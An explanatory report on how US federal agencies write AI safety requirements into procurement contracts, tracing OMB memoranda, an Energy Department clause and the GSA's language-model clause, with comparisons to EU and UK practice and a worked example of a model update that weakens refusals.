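# AI safety requirements in government procurement and long-running public programmes

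## How governments buy AI and what a safety requirement is

Government procurement is the legal process by which a public body buys goods or services from outside suppliers. Governments now buy much of their artificial intelligence (AI) this way, including chatbots for office staff, software that matches faces at airports, and programs that help assess benefit claims. Nearly 90 percent of the notable AI models of 2024 came from industry, according to Stanford University researchers cited in *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026), a review by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), the audit arm of the US Congress.

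A public body that buys an AI system usually did not train it and often cannot inspect it, and the supplier may change it without telling the buyer. The terms of the purchase largely determine what the buyer can demand. A safety requirement is a duty in those terms to limit harm from an AI system or check for it, such as by testing the system, keeping a person in charge of its decisions, or reporting its failures.

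### The growth of federal AI use

Most US federal agencies have to publish a yearly inventory of their AI "use cases", with each entry describing one application of AI. The often repeated claim that federal use more than doubled from 2023 to 2024 comes from Martorana, the Federal Chief Information Officer at the time. Martorana's *AI in Action* (2025) counted more than 1,700 uses at 37 agencies for 2024, and MeriTalk's *Feds double AI use cases in 2024 to 1700* gives 757 for 2023. GAO's *Generative AI Use and Management at Federal Agencies* (2025) shows slightly slower growth for a fixed group of 11 agencies, from 571 uses to 1,110. Within that group, uses of generative AI, which produces text or images, rose from 32 to 282.

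The newest US federal inventory, for 2025, lists 3,611 AI uses. The White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) published it on 14 April 2026, and 1,818 of the entries were in operation or on trial, according to Global Government Forum's *Number of AI use cases in the US federal government more than* (2026). Reports differ on the growth since 2024. GovExec's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026) gives 105 percent, while Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) gives 69 percent. The higher figure uses an early total of 1,757 for 2024, which later rose to 2,133, as FedScoop reported. The lower figure is better because it uses the fuller count.

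Even that figure overstates how much agencies' use of AI grew. FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB* reports that NASA went from 18 reported uses to 425, and that its spokeswoman attributed the jump to new reporting rules. Excluding NASA from both years lowers the growth to about 50 percent.

The inventory also leaves out the Department of Defense and the intelligence agencies, and under OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025), agencies certify common off-the-shelf AI in bulk instead of listing each use. Yet Defense holds 1,319 of the 1,743 federal AI contracts and 98.9 percent of their potential value, according to IBM's *Federal AI Spending in 2026* (2026). The money committed to AI has grown faster than the number of uses. Brookings' *Where does federal AI spending stand in 2026?* (2026) reports that agencies had committed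 $675 million to AI contracts in 2024, up from $261 million in 2022. Brookings' *From governance to execution in federal AI policy* puts the 2026 figure at $7.2 billion. (It gives the 2024 figure as $355 million, but the 966 percent rise it reports fits $675 million.) None of these totals shows how many of the systems are covered by safety terms.

Sterling Thomas, GAO's chief scientist, expects federal use of AI to slow over eight to ten months from late 2026, as introductory prices end and agencies start to pay full price, according to ExecutiveGov's *Agencies Urged to Manage AI Costs as Pricing Deals Expire*.

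### The steps of a purchase

A purchase begins when the programme office, the team that runs the public activity, decides what problem it wants to solve and what a system would have to do. Under OMB's *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2025), a memorandum to federal agencies, it does this with colleagues from purchasing, security, privacy, law and civil rights. They also make an initial judgment on whether the system is likely to be high-impact AI, meaning AI whose output is a principal basis for decisions with legal, material or safety effects on people.

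Gaps in requirements at this stage cause problems later. Maven analyses imagery to pick out potential targets for people to assess. The Department of Defense wanted this capability fast, so it first funded Maven without well-defined or documented requirements. Officials told GAO that they then could not hold suppliers to weekly deliveries. They are now adding measures of model performance before they award follow-on contracts.

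The next step is market research, in which programme staff and purchasing officials find out what suppliers sell. OMB encourages them to ask for demonstrations in conditions close to real use, on a network like the agency's own. A demonstration can reveal limits that a brochure omits. Officials can also use it to learn which duties suppliers would accept and which would deter them.

The contracting officer, the official with legal authority to sign, change or end a US government contract, then issues the solicitation, which states what the agency wants and on what terms. Lawyers settle the wording on intellectual property and liability, and security and privacy officials add their own conditions. The solicitation is the best place for a safety requirement, since every bidder sees it and can include its cost in the offer. After the contract is awarded, the agency has to negotiate any new requirement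 with the supplier that holds it.

During evaluation, officials compare offers against the factors set out in the solicitation. This takes technical knowledge, which many agencies are short of. Officials on a Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) project for assessing benefit claims told GAO that they struggled to write good evaluation factors because they had too few experts. If the factors don't include safety, a supplier gains no advantage in the evaluation from having better safeguards.

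When the contracting officer signs the contract at award, its clauses (the standard terms) bind the supplier. Before the system can be used, a designated official must also grant an authorisation to operate.

Contract administration is usually the longest stage. The supplier delivers, programme staff monitor the results, and security officials watch for new weaknesses. Programme staff may notice that a model has got worse, but only the contracting officer can make a modification, which is a change to a contract after signature.

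The contract then ends or continues. Many contracts contain options, which let the government extend for a further period on terms already agreed. If the agency lets the contract lapse, it has to recover its data, close the supplier's access and move the work elsewhere. These steps are easier if the original contract provided for them.

### Routes to a contract

Officials can reach an award by several legal routes, and the route affects how freely they can write safety terms.

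An agency has the most control when it awards a new contract under the Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR), the main body of rules for US federal purchasing, because it drafts the requirements for its own case. VA did this, after looking at ready-made offerings, for a system that searched veterans' survey responses for signs of suicidal thinking. Senior VA leaders told GAO that such contracts can take two years to award, with up to a year for approval.

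An agency in a hurry can instead place an order under a contract vehicle, a standing agreement with agreed terms and prices. The best known is the Federal Supply Schedule, a catalogue of approved suppliers run by the General Services Administration (GSA), the government's central purchasing agency. Ordering this way is faster because the agency does not negotiate everything again, but it must therefore accept many terms as they stand. The Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) used an existing contract to buy generative AI that helps communities plan for natural disasters, because a new contract would have missed key deadlines. Its officials then found that they could not require the supplier to carry out testing after award.

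An other transaction agreement is a US agreement for research, prototypes or follow-on production that the FAR generally does not cover. Only agencies with specific authority from Congress can use one. In July 2025 the Department of Defense made such agreements with four leading AI companies, each with a ceiling of $200 million. Other transaction agreements suit firms that do not want to build the accounting systems that ordinary federal contracts can require. They do not always include the FAR's default protections, so officials have to decide which of those to include and whether to add strong safety terms.

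### Products and services

An agency can buy AI as a product, meaning software that it tests, accepts and then owns or licenses, or as a service, meaning that it pays for continuing access to a system that the supplier runs and updates. Most of the contracts in GAO's detailed sample were for services. Officials who managed some of the most sophisticated systems told GAO that the quality of a supplier's service affected results more than the quality of its algorithms.

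A safety requirement has to cover more for an AI service than for a fixed product. A buyer can learn a good deal about a fixed product from a test at delivery, but much less about a service, because the supplier can replace the model a month later without changing the interface. Even an unchanged model can become less reliable as the world changes and its training data becomes outdated, a problem known as model drift. A service contract therefore needs repeated tests, and the buyer needs to know when the supplier changes the service.

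### Types of safety requirement

The table sorts safety requirements by what they oblige someone to do. The examples are illustrations and do not quote any particular contract.

| Type | Example |
|---|---|
| Disclosure | The supplier states what data it used to train the model and where the model is known to fail. |
| Testing | The agency runs the system on test data that the supplier has never seen, before award and at intervals afterwards. |
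| Human oversight | A trained official reviews every recommendation to refuse a benefit before the refusal takes effect. |
| Incident reporting | The supplier reports a harmful malfunction to the agency within a fixed number of hours. |
| Notice of model changes | The supplier warns the agency before it replaces a model, leaving time for a new test. |
| Limits on use | The agency may use face matching to verify travellers but not to search crowds. |
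| Right to suspend or terminate | The agency can switch the system off without penalty if it fails an agreed test. |

These duties depend on one another. A right to suspend is of little use to an agency that never hears about failures, and notice of a new model helps only if someone has the time and skill to test it.

Safety requirements also fall on different parties. According to National Law Review's summary of the federal rules for high-impact AI, agencies must provide for human intervention, offer remedies or appeals to people affected by AI-enabled decisions, and stop or pause systems that do not meet the minimum requirements. These duties bind the agency, and the supplier owes nothing under them until a contract obliges it to provide something, such as the records an appeal would need.

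Contract language is also not enough by itself. Will (2026) reported in *Keeping a human in the AI loop is ‘untenable’ due to cuts* that an IT official at the US Department of Agriculture saw no way to sustain human oversight after staff cuts. That is one official at one department, but the difficulty is general because human oversight takes staff time, which a contract clause cannot provide.

A term is a safety requirement if it limits or checks harm from the AI system. Safety requirements usually appear in the same document as terms with other purposes. OMB directs agencies to settle who owns data and intellectual property, bar suppliers from training public or commercial models on non-public government data without consent, ask for transparent prices, and avoid dependence on a single supplier. Other terms may require a chatbot's answers to be politically neutral. A buyer may have good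 reasons for all of these terms, but a system could satisfy every one and still wrongly deny people benefits.

Some ordinary contract terms also affect safety. For example, a data clause can give the agency its usage records, and nobody can investigate an incident without them. Price matters too, because an agency that can barely afford a system is unlikely to pay for independent tests of it.

### Three calendars

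A long-running programme is a public activity that a government funds and contracts for over many years, such as a benefits system or a weapons programme. It follows three schedules, and officials have to fit a new safety requirement into all of them.

The requirements calendar sets when the programme office revises its statement of what the system must do, often at a planned upgrade or formal review. The budget calendar sets when the office can ask for money. As Brookings notes, US budgeting begins a year and a half before the fiscal year it pays for, so agencies must forecast their AI needs long before they know what will be on sale. The contract calendar depends on award dates, options and expiry, and differs between contracts.

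Suppose a US benefits agency decides in January 2027 that an outside tester should check its claims model every year. The federal fiscal year starts on 1 October, and work on the budget for the year starting in October 2027 began around April 2026. The first budget that can include the tester's fee from the outset is therefore the one that starts in October 2028. If the supplier's contract comes up for renewal in March 2027, the agency can ask for access for the tester then, but it has no money set aside for the fee. If it waits for the money, the contract may run for another year or more without the test. Officials can sometimes shift funds or agree a contract change between renewals. Otherwise, the requirement takes effect only once both the budget and the contract provide for it.

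### Why procurement carries AI policy

Governments put so much AI policy into purchasing because they can do so without a new statute. Public bodies can already set terms for what they buy, so they can include a duty in their next solicitation that a legislature might debate for years. The Federation of American Scientists' *How State Should Purchase AI to Ensure Accountable Use* (2026) makes this case for US states, where AI legislation can be hard to pass, and calls procurement the first line of defence for responsible AI in the public sector.

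The same analysis suggests that states have made little use of the opportunity. Across thousands of AI contracts in California, Florida and Utah, 77 percent of provisions were boilerplate, 5.3 percent concerned transparency and 2.4 percent concerned fairness and accountability. These shares are a rough guide, because a single well-drafted clause in a 40-clause contract would make up only 2.5 percent of it. The finding matters because some of the contracts last a decade or more, and a state that leaves out a right to test may have to wait that long for its next easy chance to add one.

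A government's purchasing power affects only companies that want to sell to it, and only the systems it buys. Policy set through purchasing is also easy to reverse. OMB's purchasing memorandum of April 2025 replaced one from the previous administration, and a later administration can withdraw it. Such a memorandum binds agencies, not their suppliers, so a company's obligations do not change until a contracting officer writes the new duty into its contract.

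## How a policy becomes a contract term

A safety requirement for US federal AI purchases can begin in a statute, an executive order or an OMB memorandum. It then passes through agency policy, and sometimes a regulation, before a contracting officer puts it into a contract. Officials at each stage can narrow the requirement, add to it or let it lapse.

| Layer | Whom it binds | Time to make | What undoes it |
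|---|---|---|---|
| Statute | The bodies it names | Usually years | Another statute |
| Executive order | Federal agencies | As fast as the president chooses | A later order |
| OMB memorandum | Federal agencies | Two to five months in recent cases | A new memorandum, or its own expiry date |
| Agency policy | The agency's own officials | Months | A decision by the agency |
| Regulation | Agencies, and suppliers through its clauses | Often more than a year | Another rulemaking |
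| Class deviation | One agency's contracting officers, and suppliers through its clauses | Weeks or months | A decision by the agency |
| Clause | Nobody until it is in a contract | Weeks or months, alongside a policy or regulation | New wording, for future contracts only |
| Signed contract | The agency and the supplier | Months, or up to two years | Modification, termination or expiry |

### The layers of authority

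Congress has legislated on AI purchasing, but its instructions went to OMB and not to suppliers. The Advancing American AI Act of 2022 told OMB to find a way of aligning AI contracts with its guidance on how agencies use AI. A statute is hard to repeal, yet officials can still be slow to carry it out. OMB had until June 2021 to issue guidance under an earlier law and an executive order, according to Hickok (2026), in *White House Takes Aim at Biased AI in Government, Leaves Key Gaps*. It missed the deadline and published its first guidance in 2024. (Hickok's organisation, the Center for AI and Digital Policy, campaigned for that guidance.)

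An executive order is quicker, but it usually leaves the detail to OMB. OMB published a draft of its first memorandum on agencies' use of AI on 1 November 2023 and took public comments for about five weeks (OMB, *Guidance on Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use*, 2024). It issued the final text on 28 March 2024, 148 days later.

Each agency then has to turn OMB's memorandum into directions for its own contracting officers, because the memorandum does not bind suppliers. OMB confirmed this limit in a footnote to its purchasing memorandum M-24-18, *Advancing the Responsible Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2024).

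The FAR Council, the group of agencies that writes the FAR, can instead add a clause that applies across the whole government. It normally publishes a proposal, takes comments and then issues a final rule. A class deviation is faster because it lets an agency depart from its purchasing rules before any formal rulemaking. The General Services Administration took this route for its AI clause in the autumn of 2026, according to *‘Hallelujah’: Stakeholders react with praise and concern to GSA AI acquisitions clause* (Will, 2026).

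Contract terms can outlast the policy they came from. If OMB withdraws a memorandum, the terms that agencies have already written into contracts remain in force until the contracts end or the parties change them.

### From executive order to clause in 289 days

President Trump signed Executive Order 14319, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, on 23 July 2025. It sets two "unbiased AI principles" for the large language models (LLMs, the type of AI behind most chatbots) that agencies buy. Truth-seeking means that a model should answer factual questions truthfully and acknowledge uncertainty. Ideological neutrality means that developers should not deliberately build partisan judgments into a model's answers. Neutrality is not a safety requirement, and truth-seeking is only partly one. But every step from the order to contract wording can be dated, and some of the terms that agencies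 added along the way concern safety.

OMB issued its instructions, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025), or M-26-04, on 11 December 2025, 141 days after the order. It gave agencies another 90 days, until 11 March 2026, to update their purchasing policies. The Department of Energy missed that deadline by 58 days. On 8 May it sent contracting officers a letter, also titled *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2026), with a ready-made clause.

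One department therefore had a usable clause 289 days after the president's signature, but the clause still had to be included in a signed contract.

OMB required contract terms in every LLM solicitation issued after 11 December, three months before agencies' policies for writing those terms were due. For the 148 days until the letter appeared, Energy's contracting officers had to include such terms without the department's clause to copy.

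#### What M-26-04 asks of suppliers

For each LLM purchase, OMB tells agencies to ask for four things:

- an acceptable use policy, which sets out what the developer permits and forbids;
- a model, system or data card, which summarises training, known risks and test scores;
- guidance for users, such as tutorials;
- a way for users to report answers that breach the two principles.

An agency that needs more assurance can ask about training steps that affect accuracy, the model's standing instructions, its content filters and the results of bias tests. It can also ask about red teaming, in which testers try to make the model misbehave, and about changes the developer made to satisfy foreign regulators. OMB advises agencies not to demand sensitive technical data such as model weights, the numbers that encode what a model has learned.

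Agencies should make compliance a material condition of eligibility and payment. This supports termination for default if a supplier refuses to correct a breach.

National security systems are exempt from these rules, although OMB encourages agencies to apply the principles to them where practicable. The rules also exclude AI that a contractor uses for its own administration. An agency need only carry out its own checks on a model under a free open-source licence. Agencies decide whether to cover models other than LLMs. OMB asks for changes to existing contracts "to the extent practicable". The memorandum expires on 11 December 2027 unless OMB extends it.

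Agencies often buy access to an LLM through a reseller, and OMB concedes that the information agencies get then depends on the developer's willingness to cooperate. A reseller can sign a contract that promises neutral answers without having any control over how the model was trained.

Hickok criticises M-26-04 for setting no minimum level of detail for the cards, which lets suppliers give generic answers. This is a fair objection, since OMB only describes what such cards often include. She also objects that OMB relies on suppliers' own evaluations and does not ask for independent ones. M-25-22, OMB's purchasing memorandum of April 2025, partly fills this gap because it still applies and requires contracts to allow independent testing. Finally, she complains that users' reports go to the supplier, which has an interest in playing them down. This is only partly right, because OMB also requires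 agencies to set up their own reporting process.

#### What the Energy Department changed

The Department of Energy's version is narrower than OMB's policy in some respects. OMB covers any LLM an agency procures and tells agencies to ask about LLMs built into other software. The department applies its letter only where AI is a "predominant function" of the purchase, so a product with a chatbot as a minor feature may not be covered.

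The department also excludes its management and operating contracts for now. Contractors run most of its national laboratories under these agreements, so the policy does not cover a large part of its research. Energy cites the complexity of applying the rules to research and development and promises further guidance. M-26-04 has no general exemption for research, although M-25-22 does.

The department went further than OMB in other respects. Before it issues a solicitation, the programme office must complete an AI impact assessment that covers areas such as privacy, security, bias and human oversight. For high-impact AI, the Chief AI Officer must agree in writing before award, and legal and cybersecurity officials must review the purchase.

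The clause itself contains several safety requirements that M-26-04 does not impose on every purchase. The supplier must:

- document where the system is known to fail;
- give advance written notice of changes likely to affect accuracy, neutrality or safety;
- check each year that the system still complies;
- let the agency log and audit its use;
- treat the system's outputs as advisory, without presenting them as a replacement for human judgment in decisions with legal or significant effects.

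These duties also apply to subcontractors at every tier. If a supplier fails to correct a breach, the department can withhold payment, suspend particular functions of the AI system, record the failure in the supplier's performance history or seek to terminate the contract. The department introduced these terms in response to an order about political bias.

The clause also has weak points. It does not specify how many days' notice the supplier must give of a change, or how quickly the supplier must fix inaccurate answers. The supplier runs the bias tests and hands over summaries only when asked. The test material is to be "Contractor provided, government approved Government-defined test suites", so it is unclear who writes the tests. The instructions to contracting officers are inconsistent, because the letter covers goods and services but the text prescribing the clause lists only types of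 service contract.

It is unclear whether agencies will use remedies like these. Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, told a Senate subcommittee that the repercussions for selling the government an inaccurate model were "pretty harsh". Hickok wrote in March 2026 that the administration had taken no such action over xAI's model Grok. A coalition that included her organisation had complained to OMB that Grok's output was neither objective nor neutral.

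### What survived a change of president

The Biden administration's two main AI memoranda were OMB's *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), or M-24-10, on how agencies use AI, and M-24-18, issued in September 2024, on how they buy it. On 23 January 2025 President Trump signed an order requiring OMB to revise M-24-18, according to Akin Gump's *OMB Issues Memorandum on Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2025). On 3 April OMB replaced M-24-10 with M-25-21 and M-24-18 with M-25-22. The Biden memoranda had lasted 371 and 191 days respectively.

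M-24-18 had even less time to affect contracts. Its general terms applied to solicitations issued from 23 March 2025, 180 days after publication, and OMB withdrew it 11 days later. Terms for AI that affected people's rights or safety had an earlier deadline of 1 December 2024, so agencies had about four months to work with them.

The replacement had a 180-day delay of its own, which ran until 30 September 2025, so for almost six months neither memorandum's general contract terms were compulsory for new solicitations. Agencies had until late December, three months after the terms took effect, to update their internal procedures.

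Much of the purchasing policy stayed the same, although a White House statement carried by the Benton Institute's *Fact Sheet* presented the new memoranda as a fundamental shift in direction. The table compares the two purchasing memoranda on the points that matter most for safety.

| Subject | M-24-18 (2024) | M-25-22 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Training commercial models on non-public agency data | Contracts should forbid it without the agency's consent | Same |
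| Agency's ability to test and monitor during the contract | Compulsory for AI affecting rights or safety | Compulsory for AI contracts generally, where applicable |
| Disclosure of test results | Contracts must not stop the agency from disclosing them | Contracts must not stop the agency from disclosing them internally |
| Notice of new AI features | Officials should require it | Agencies should consider requiring it |
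| Serious incidents | Supplier reports within 72 hours, or in a time suited to the severity | No specific term |
| Tests for discrimination | Supplier provides results where appropriate | No specific term |
| Notices and appeals for people affected | Contracts secure the supplier information that agencies need | No specific term |
| Realistic AI-generated images, audio and video | Supplier makes them identifiable, in contracts for general-use generative AI | No specific term |

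The wider right to test is a gain, since OMB had earlier required it only for AI that affected rights or safety. The loss of incident reporting probably matters more, because an agency can test a system every three months and still not learn of a failure that the supplier noticed between tests.

Some of the missing duties remain in a weaker form. M-25-22 requires contracts to ensure compliance with M-25-21's minimum practices for high-impact AI, so an agency could still require the supplier to provide records for an appeal or to report incidents within 72 hours. But OMB no longer tells agencies to include those terms, so whether a contract has them depends more on the officials who draft it.

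In the 2022 Act, Congress instructed OMB to set a purchasing policy but left most of its content to the administration in office. The instruction stayed in force after the change of president, and both administrations issued their purchasing memoranda under the same section of the Act.

### The case for a government-wide rule

A clause in the FAR would give suppliers one text for all agencies, and a new administration could not formally repeal it by memorandum. The FAR Council is already rewriting the regulation. It began in 2025 with model class deviations, which let agencies use new text immediately, and published the first four of 12 planned proposals on 23 June 2026, according to *FAR Council Begins Rulemaking to Implement FAR Overhaul* (2026).

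Those four proposals revise 20 parts of the FAR, including Part 39, on information technology, and Part 40, on information security. The council gave the public 30 days to comment (Hogan Lovells, *FAR council releases multiple RFO proposed rules*, 2026). It received 109 comments, and National Law Review reports that many commenters supported a simpler system but worried about transparency, predictability and contractors' rights.

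A new AI duty would fit awkwardly into the overhaul of the Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR), which aims to cut the regulation back towards what statutes require. Menaka Kalaskar, who leads the US government legal team at the software company Palantir, argued in July 2026 that no statute or other rule required the General Services Administration's AI clause. She said the government could put such a clause in the FAR overhaul if it really needed one (FedScoop, *Despite revisions, GSA’s proposed AI acquisition rule still falls short, stakeholders say*). Palantir later claimed that the agency had no independent authority to make a government-wide rule (FedScoop, *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show*).

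Palantir's argument has some merit, because a supplier can face conflicting versions of the same duty when agencies write their own clauses. But the company also objected to the clause's substance, and a FAR rulemaking would have delayed terms it did not want. A FAR rule is also less secure than its formal process suggests. The FAR overhaul began with deviations that let agencies depart from the existing text long before the council had finished replacing it.

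On 27 October 2026, industry and legal experts were still urging the FAR Council to act, according to Federal News Network's *Industry, legal experts urge FAR Council to set standards for AI* (2026). The article identified the lack of any federal acquisition rule on how agencies may use AI to evaluate bids. Such a rule would protect bidders from faulty assessments, but it would not by itself require a supplier to test a benefits system or report its failures.

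### The European Union and the United Kingdom

The EU places many duties on suppliers by law and offers contract wording separately. Its AI Act applies directly in every member state. As its provisions take effect, they bind companies that supply high-risk AI systems and organisations that use them, including public bodies, regardless of their contracts.

Alongside the Act, a network of public buyers supported by the European Commission publishes model contractual clauses for AI, which it updated in March 2025. They grew out of standard terms that the city of Amsterdam developed in 2018. The full version is for high-risk systems and a lighter one is for other AI. A buyer attaches the clauses to its main contract, which still has to cover matters such as price, delivery and liability. The clauses cover risk management, data quality, documentation, human oversight, accuracy and security, and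 largely follow the Act's headings.

The clauses are voluntary. A European buyer that leaves them out loses a contractual remedy, but a supplier of a high-risk system still has its duties under the Act. A US agency that leaves out a safety term usually has no general AI statute to rely on instead.

The United Kingdom relies mainly on guidance. The Cabinet Office issues procurement policy notes, which set out how central government departments and their associated bodies should buy. It published its note on AI in March 2024 and reissued it as PPN 017 in February 2025, when a new procurement law took effect. The note is mostly about transparency. It includes questions buyers can ask bidders about whether they used AI to write their tender and whether they will use it to deliver the service. The government's 2020 procurement guidelines and 2025 AI Playbook give broader advice on buying and using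 AI. A department that follows all of this advice may still have to draft its own contract terms on testing, incidents and suspension.

There is little evidence on how either approach is used. Buyers do not have to report when they adopt the EU clauses or ask the British questions, and there appears to be no official count of the contracts affected, so it is not possible to say whether voluntary wording affects more contracts than an American memorandum does, or whether it improves the systems that governments buy.

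## The US General Services Administration's clause for language models

The General Services Administration (GSA) is the government's central purchasing agency, so it can set terms for far more systems than the Department of Energy can. Its terms for buying LLMs are in clause 552.239-7001. GSA released a first draft on 6 March 2026 and a revision on 17 June. It issued the final text on 28 September as a class deviation, which took effect on 19 October.

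Burr & Forman's *GSA Releases Draft AI Clause Ahead of Upcoming MAS Refresh* (2026) described the first draft as the most comprehensive attempt yet to define federal contractors' obligations when they use AI in their work. Much of the clause concerns data and intellectual property. For example, suppliers may not use government data to train models for other customers and must delete it when the contract ends. Less of the clause concerns safety. Most of the safety duties remain after two revisions, and the right to suspend is stronger, but the clause now covers fewer systems and companies.

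### What changed between March and September

| Subject | Draft of 6 March | Revision of 17 June | Final text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | All contracts for AI capabilities | Contracts where an LLM processes government data, except common commercial products and incidental uses | Purchases where an LLM is a material feature and government data goes into it or comes out of it |
| Foreign components | Banned | Supplier must maximise use of LLMs from US-incorporated companies | Supplier must maximise use of LLMs developed and run in the US, with exemptions for some open-source AI |
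| Permitted government uses | Any lawful purpose, and the system may not refuse because of the supplier's discretionary policies | Narrower licence, without the ban on refusals | Licence to use the LLM; the clause overrides conflicting supplier terms |
| Neutrality | "Commercial efforts" to follow the unbiased AI principles | Firm duty to follow them, with a ban on building in partisan bias | "Reasonable efforts" towards accuracy and objectivity |
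| Flow-down | Supplier answers for every company that provides the AI | Four companion clauses for four supply-chain roles | Subcontractors that handle government data |
| Supplier liability | Reasonable removal costs, without a cap, after termination for breach of the neutrality principles | Capped removal costs, and a chance to correct a breach before termination | Removal costs of up to 25 percent of the affected order |
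| Right to suspend | Until the supplier resolves performance problems | Same | At any time |

The March text, GSA's *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), would have covered chatbots, face matching and software that scores benefit claims. The June revision covered only LLMs and, according to Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026), exempted those inside common commercial products such as word processors. GSA partly reversed that exemption in September. According to *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*, an alert from the law firm Wiley, the final text expressly covers document and productivity tools in which an LLM is a material feature.

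The most important deletion for safety was the March draft's ban on refusals. That draft let the government use an AI system for "any lawful Government purpose" and barred the system from refusing requests on the basis of the supplier's discretionary policies. It did not require anyone to retrain a model or alter its weights, so a supplier could have kept refusals trained into the model, but perhaps not a separate filter that enforced its own usage policy. Yet the same draft required suppliers to warn the government when safety guardrails became weaker. Burr & Forman linked the ban to the Department of Defense's dispute with Anthropic. GSA removed the ban in June, according to Wiley's *GSA Seeks Comment on Updated AI Contract Clause* (2026).

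The neutrality duty became stricter in June, then looser in the final text. The March version required suppliers to make "commercial efforts" to follow the principles in President Trump's 2025 order. The June revision made compliance mandatory and forbade suppliers to introduce partisan bias through training data, fine-tuning or a model's standing instructions, according to a comparison on Mondaq (2026). The final text drops most of this language. Will found two remaining provisions, which require suppliers to provide documents about the principles on request and allow the government to test for "unsolicited ideological content".

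The change in liability also matters for safety. Under the March draft, a supplier had to pay for the removal of its system only if the agency ended the contract over a breach of the neutrality principles. It owed nothing under that term for letting its safeguards weaken. According to FedScoop's *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*, the final text applies to terminations for cause generally but caps the cost. On an order worth $4 million, the supplier would pay at most $1 million.

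### The safety duties in the final text

The supplier in the table is the prime contractor, the company that signs the contract with the government.

| Duty or right | Trigger | Who acts | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human oversight and traceability | Any covered system | Supplier | Throughout the contract |
| Summary of steps | The system reasons in stages, retrieves material or acts as an agent | Supplier | Throughout the contract |
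| Notice of weaker safeguards | A material change reduces guardrails, or makes outputs more biased, less truthful or worse | Supplier | Seven calendar days |
| Notice of a new model | The supplier plans to add or replace an LLM | Supplier | 30 calendar days beforehand |
| Notice of a model's withdrawal | The developer announces that it will retire the model | Supplier | Five business days after the announcement |
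| Incident report | An incident may affect government data in the LLM | Supplier | 72 hours after discovery, then daily updates |
| Notice of a breach | Material violation of the clause | Supplier | 72 hours after "actual knowledge" |
| Testing | The government decides to test | Government | No fixed date |
| Suspension | The government decides to suspend | Government | At any time |

The deadlines for new models, withdrawals, incidents and breaches come from Legal 500's *GSA’s New AI Contracting Clause* (2026).

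#### Human oversight and the summary of steps

MeriTalk reports that a supplier must give the government "commercially reasonable means" of human oversight, intervention and tracing for the use named in the contract. The March draft required a means of oversight but did not limit it to what was commercially reasonable. A supplier can now argue that the clause does not require an expensive control, such as a pause before every action.

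The duty to summarise steps matters most for agents, systems that carry out a series of actions with little supervision. If an agent searches a case file, drafts a letter and sends it, an official should be able to see those three steps in an audit trail that other software can read, and on screen if the system has a user interface. MeriTalk notes that the duty covers a summary of recorded steps, not the model's internal reasoning. An action that the system never logs may therefore not appear. The March draft was more detailed, requiring at least the reasons for choosing one model over another, links to the sources behind each answer, and excerpts from those sources.

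#### Incident reports

Suppliers must report incidents that threaten the confidentiality, integrity or availability of government data. The June revision was broader and could have required reports about incidents elsewhere in the supply chain that did not affect that data, according to Mondaq. Suppliers must use the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency's reporting form and keep the evidence for 90 days. A report made under FedRAMP, the government's security approval programme for cloud services, can count if it contains substantially the same information and the contracting officer receives it at the same time.

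The 72-hour reporting duty covers security incidents, so it would probably not apply if a chatbot gave thousands of people wrong advice about their benefits without threatening government data.

#### Testing and suspension

The government can run automated tests for bias, truthfulness, safety and any other factor it chooses. The March draft specified that agencies could run their own benchmarks on the live system at any time, that the supplier had to provide the interfaces, and that the government could keep its test questions secret. Secrecy stops a supplier from tuning its model to the test, but it also makes a bad result hard to challenge.

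The final text lets the government suspend use "at any time", so an agency no longer needs to cite a performance problem. It does not have to wait for a supplier's report or prove that the supplier broke the contract.

### When a model update weakens refusals

In an invented example, a reseller supplies an agency with a chatbot built on another company's model, and the developer updates the model on 2 November 2026. On a test of 100 dangerous requests, such as requests for working malware, the old version refused 98 and the new one refuses 90. The clause applies because the LLM is the main feature of the product and staff enter government data into it.

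Which notice is due depends on whether the developer replaced the model or only adjusted it. Replacing an LLM counts as a material change, so the reseller should have given written notice by 3 October, 30 days before the change. If the developer only retuned the existing model, the reseller could deny that the change was material. Legal 500 lists separate rules for declines in safety and performance, which suggests that GSA also meant to cover changes short of a replacement.

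The seven-day notice also depends on the word "material". FedScoop quotes the trigger as a "material change that materially increases" output bias, decreases safety guardrails or behavioural constraints, or degrades performance. The March draft referred to "any AI service change", so the final wording appears to add a condition that the change itself be material. If a model's dangerous answers rose from 2 to 10 in 100, the reseller could describe the result as an eight-percentage-point fall in refusals, while the agency could describe it as a fivefold increase in dangerous answers. FedScoop's account gives no percentage threshold for "material".

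The deadline for notice also depends on when the seven days start, which FedScoop's report of the final text does not specify. Suppose the reseller learns of the test result on 20 November. If the seven days run from the update, notice was due on 9 November. If they run from the day the supplier identifies the problem, as in the March draft, notice is due on 27 November.

"Actual knowledge" applies to a different notice, the one for material violations of the clause. If the reseller missed a deadline on 9 November and learned of this on 20 November, it would have until 23 November to report the breach, provided the breach was material. Actual knowledge generally covers only what a supplier knows, not what a careful supplier would have found out. A reseller that never tests refusals may therefore never have to report this breach, which gives it a reason not to test.

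Who runs the model may determine whether the reseller hears from the developer. If the developer hosts it, the developer handles the agency's data, and the reseller must pass the relevant duties on to the developer. If the reseller runs a downloaded copy on its own servers, the developer may never handle that data, in which case the clause does not require the reseller to bind the developer to those duties.

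The words "reasonable efforts" give the agency little protection here because they apply to the duty to make the model answer factual questions accurately and objectively. A model that gives correct instructions for writing malware could satisfy that duty. The update is also not a reportable security incident unless it may affect government data.

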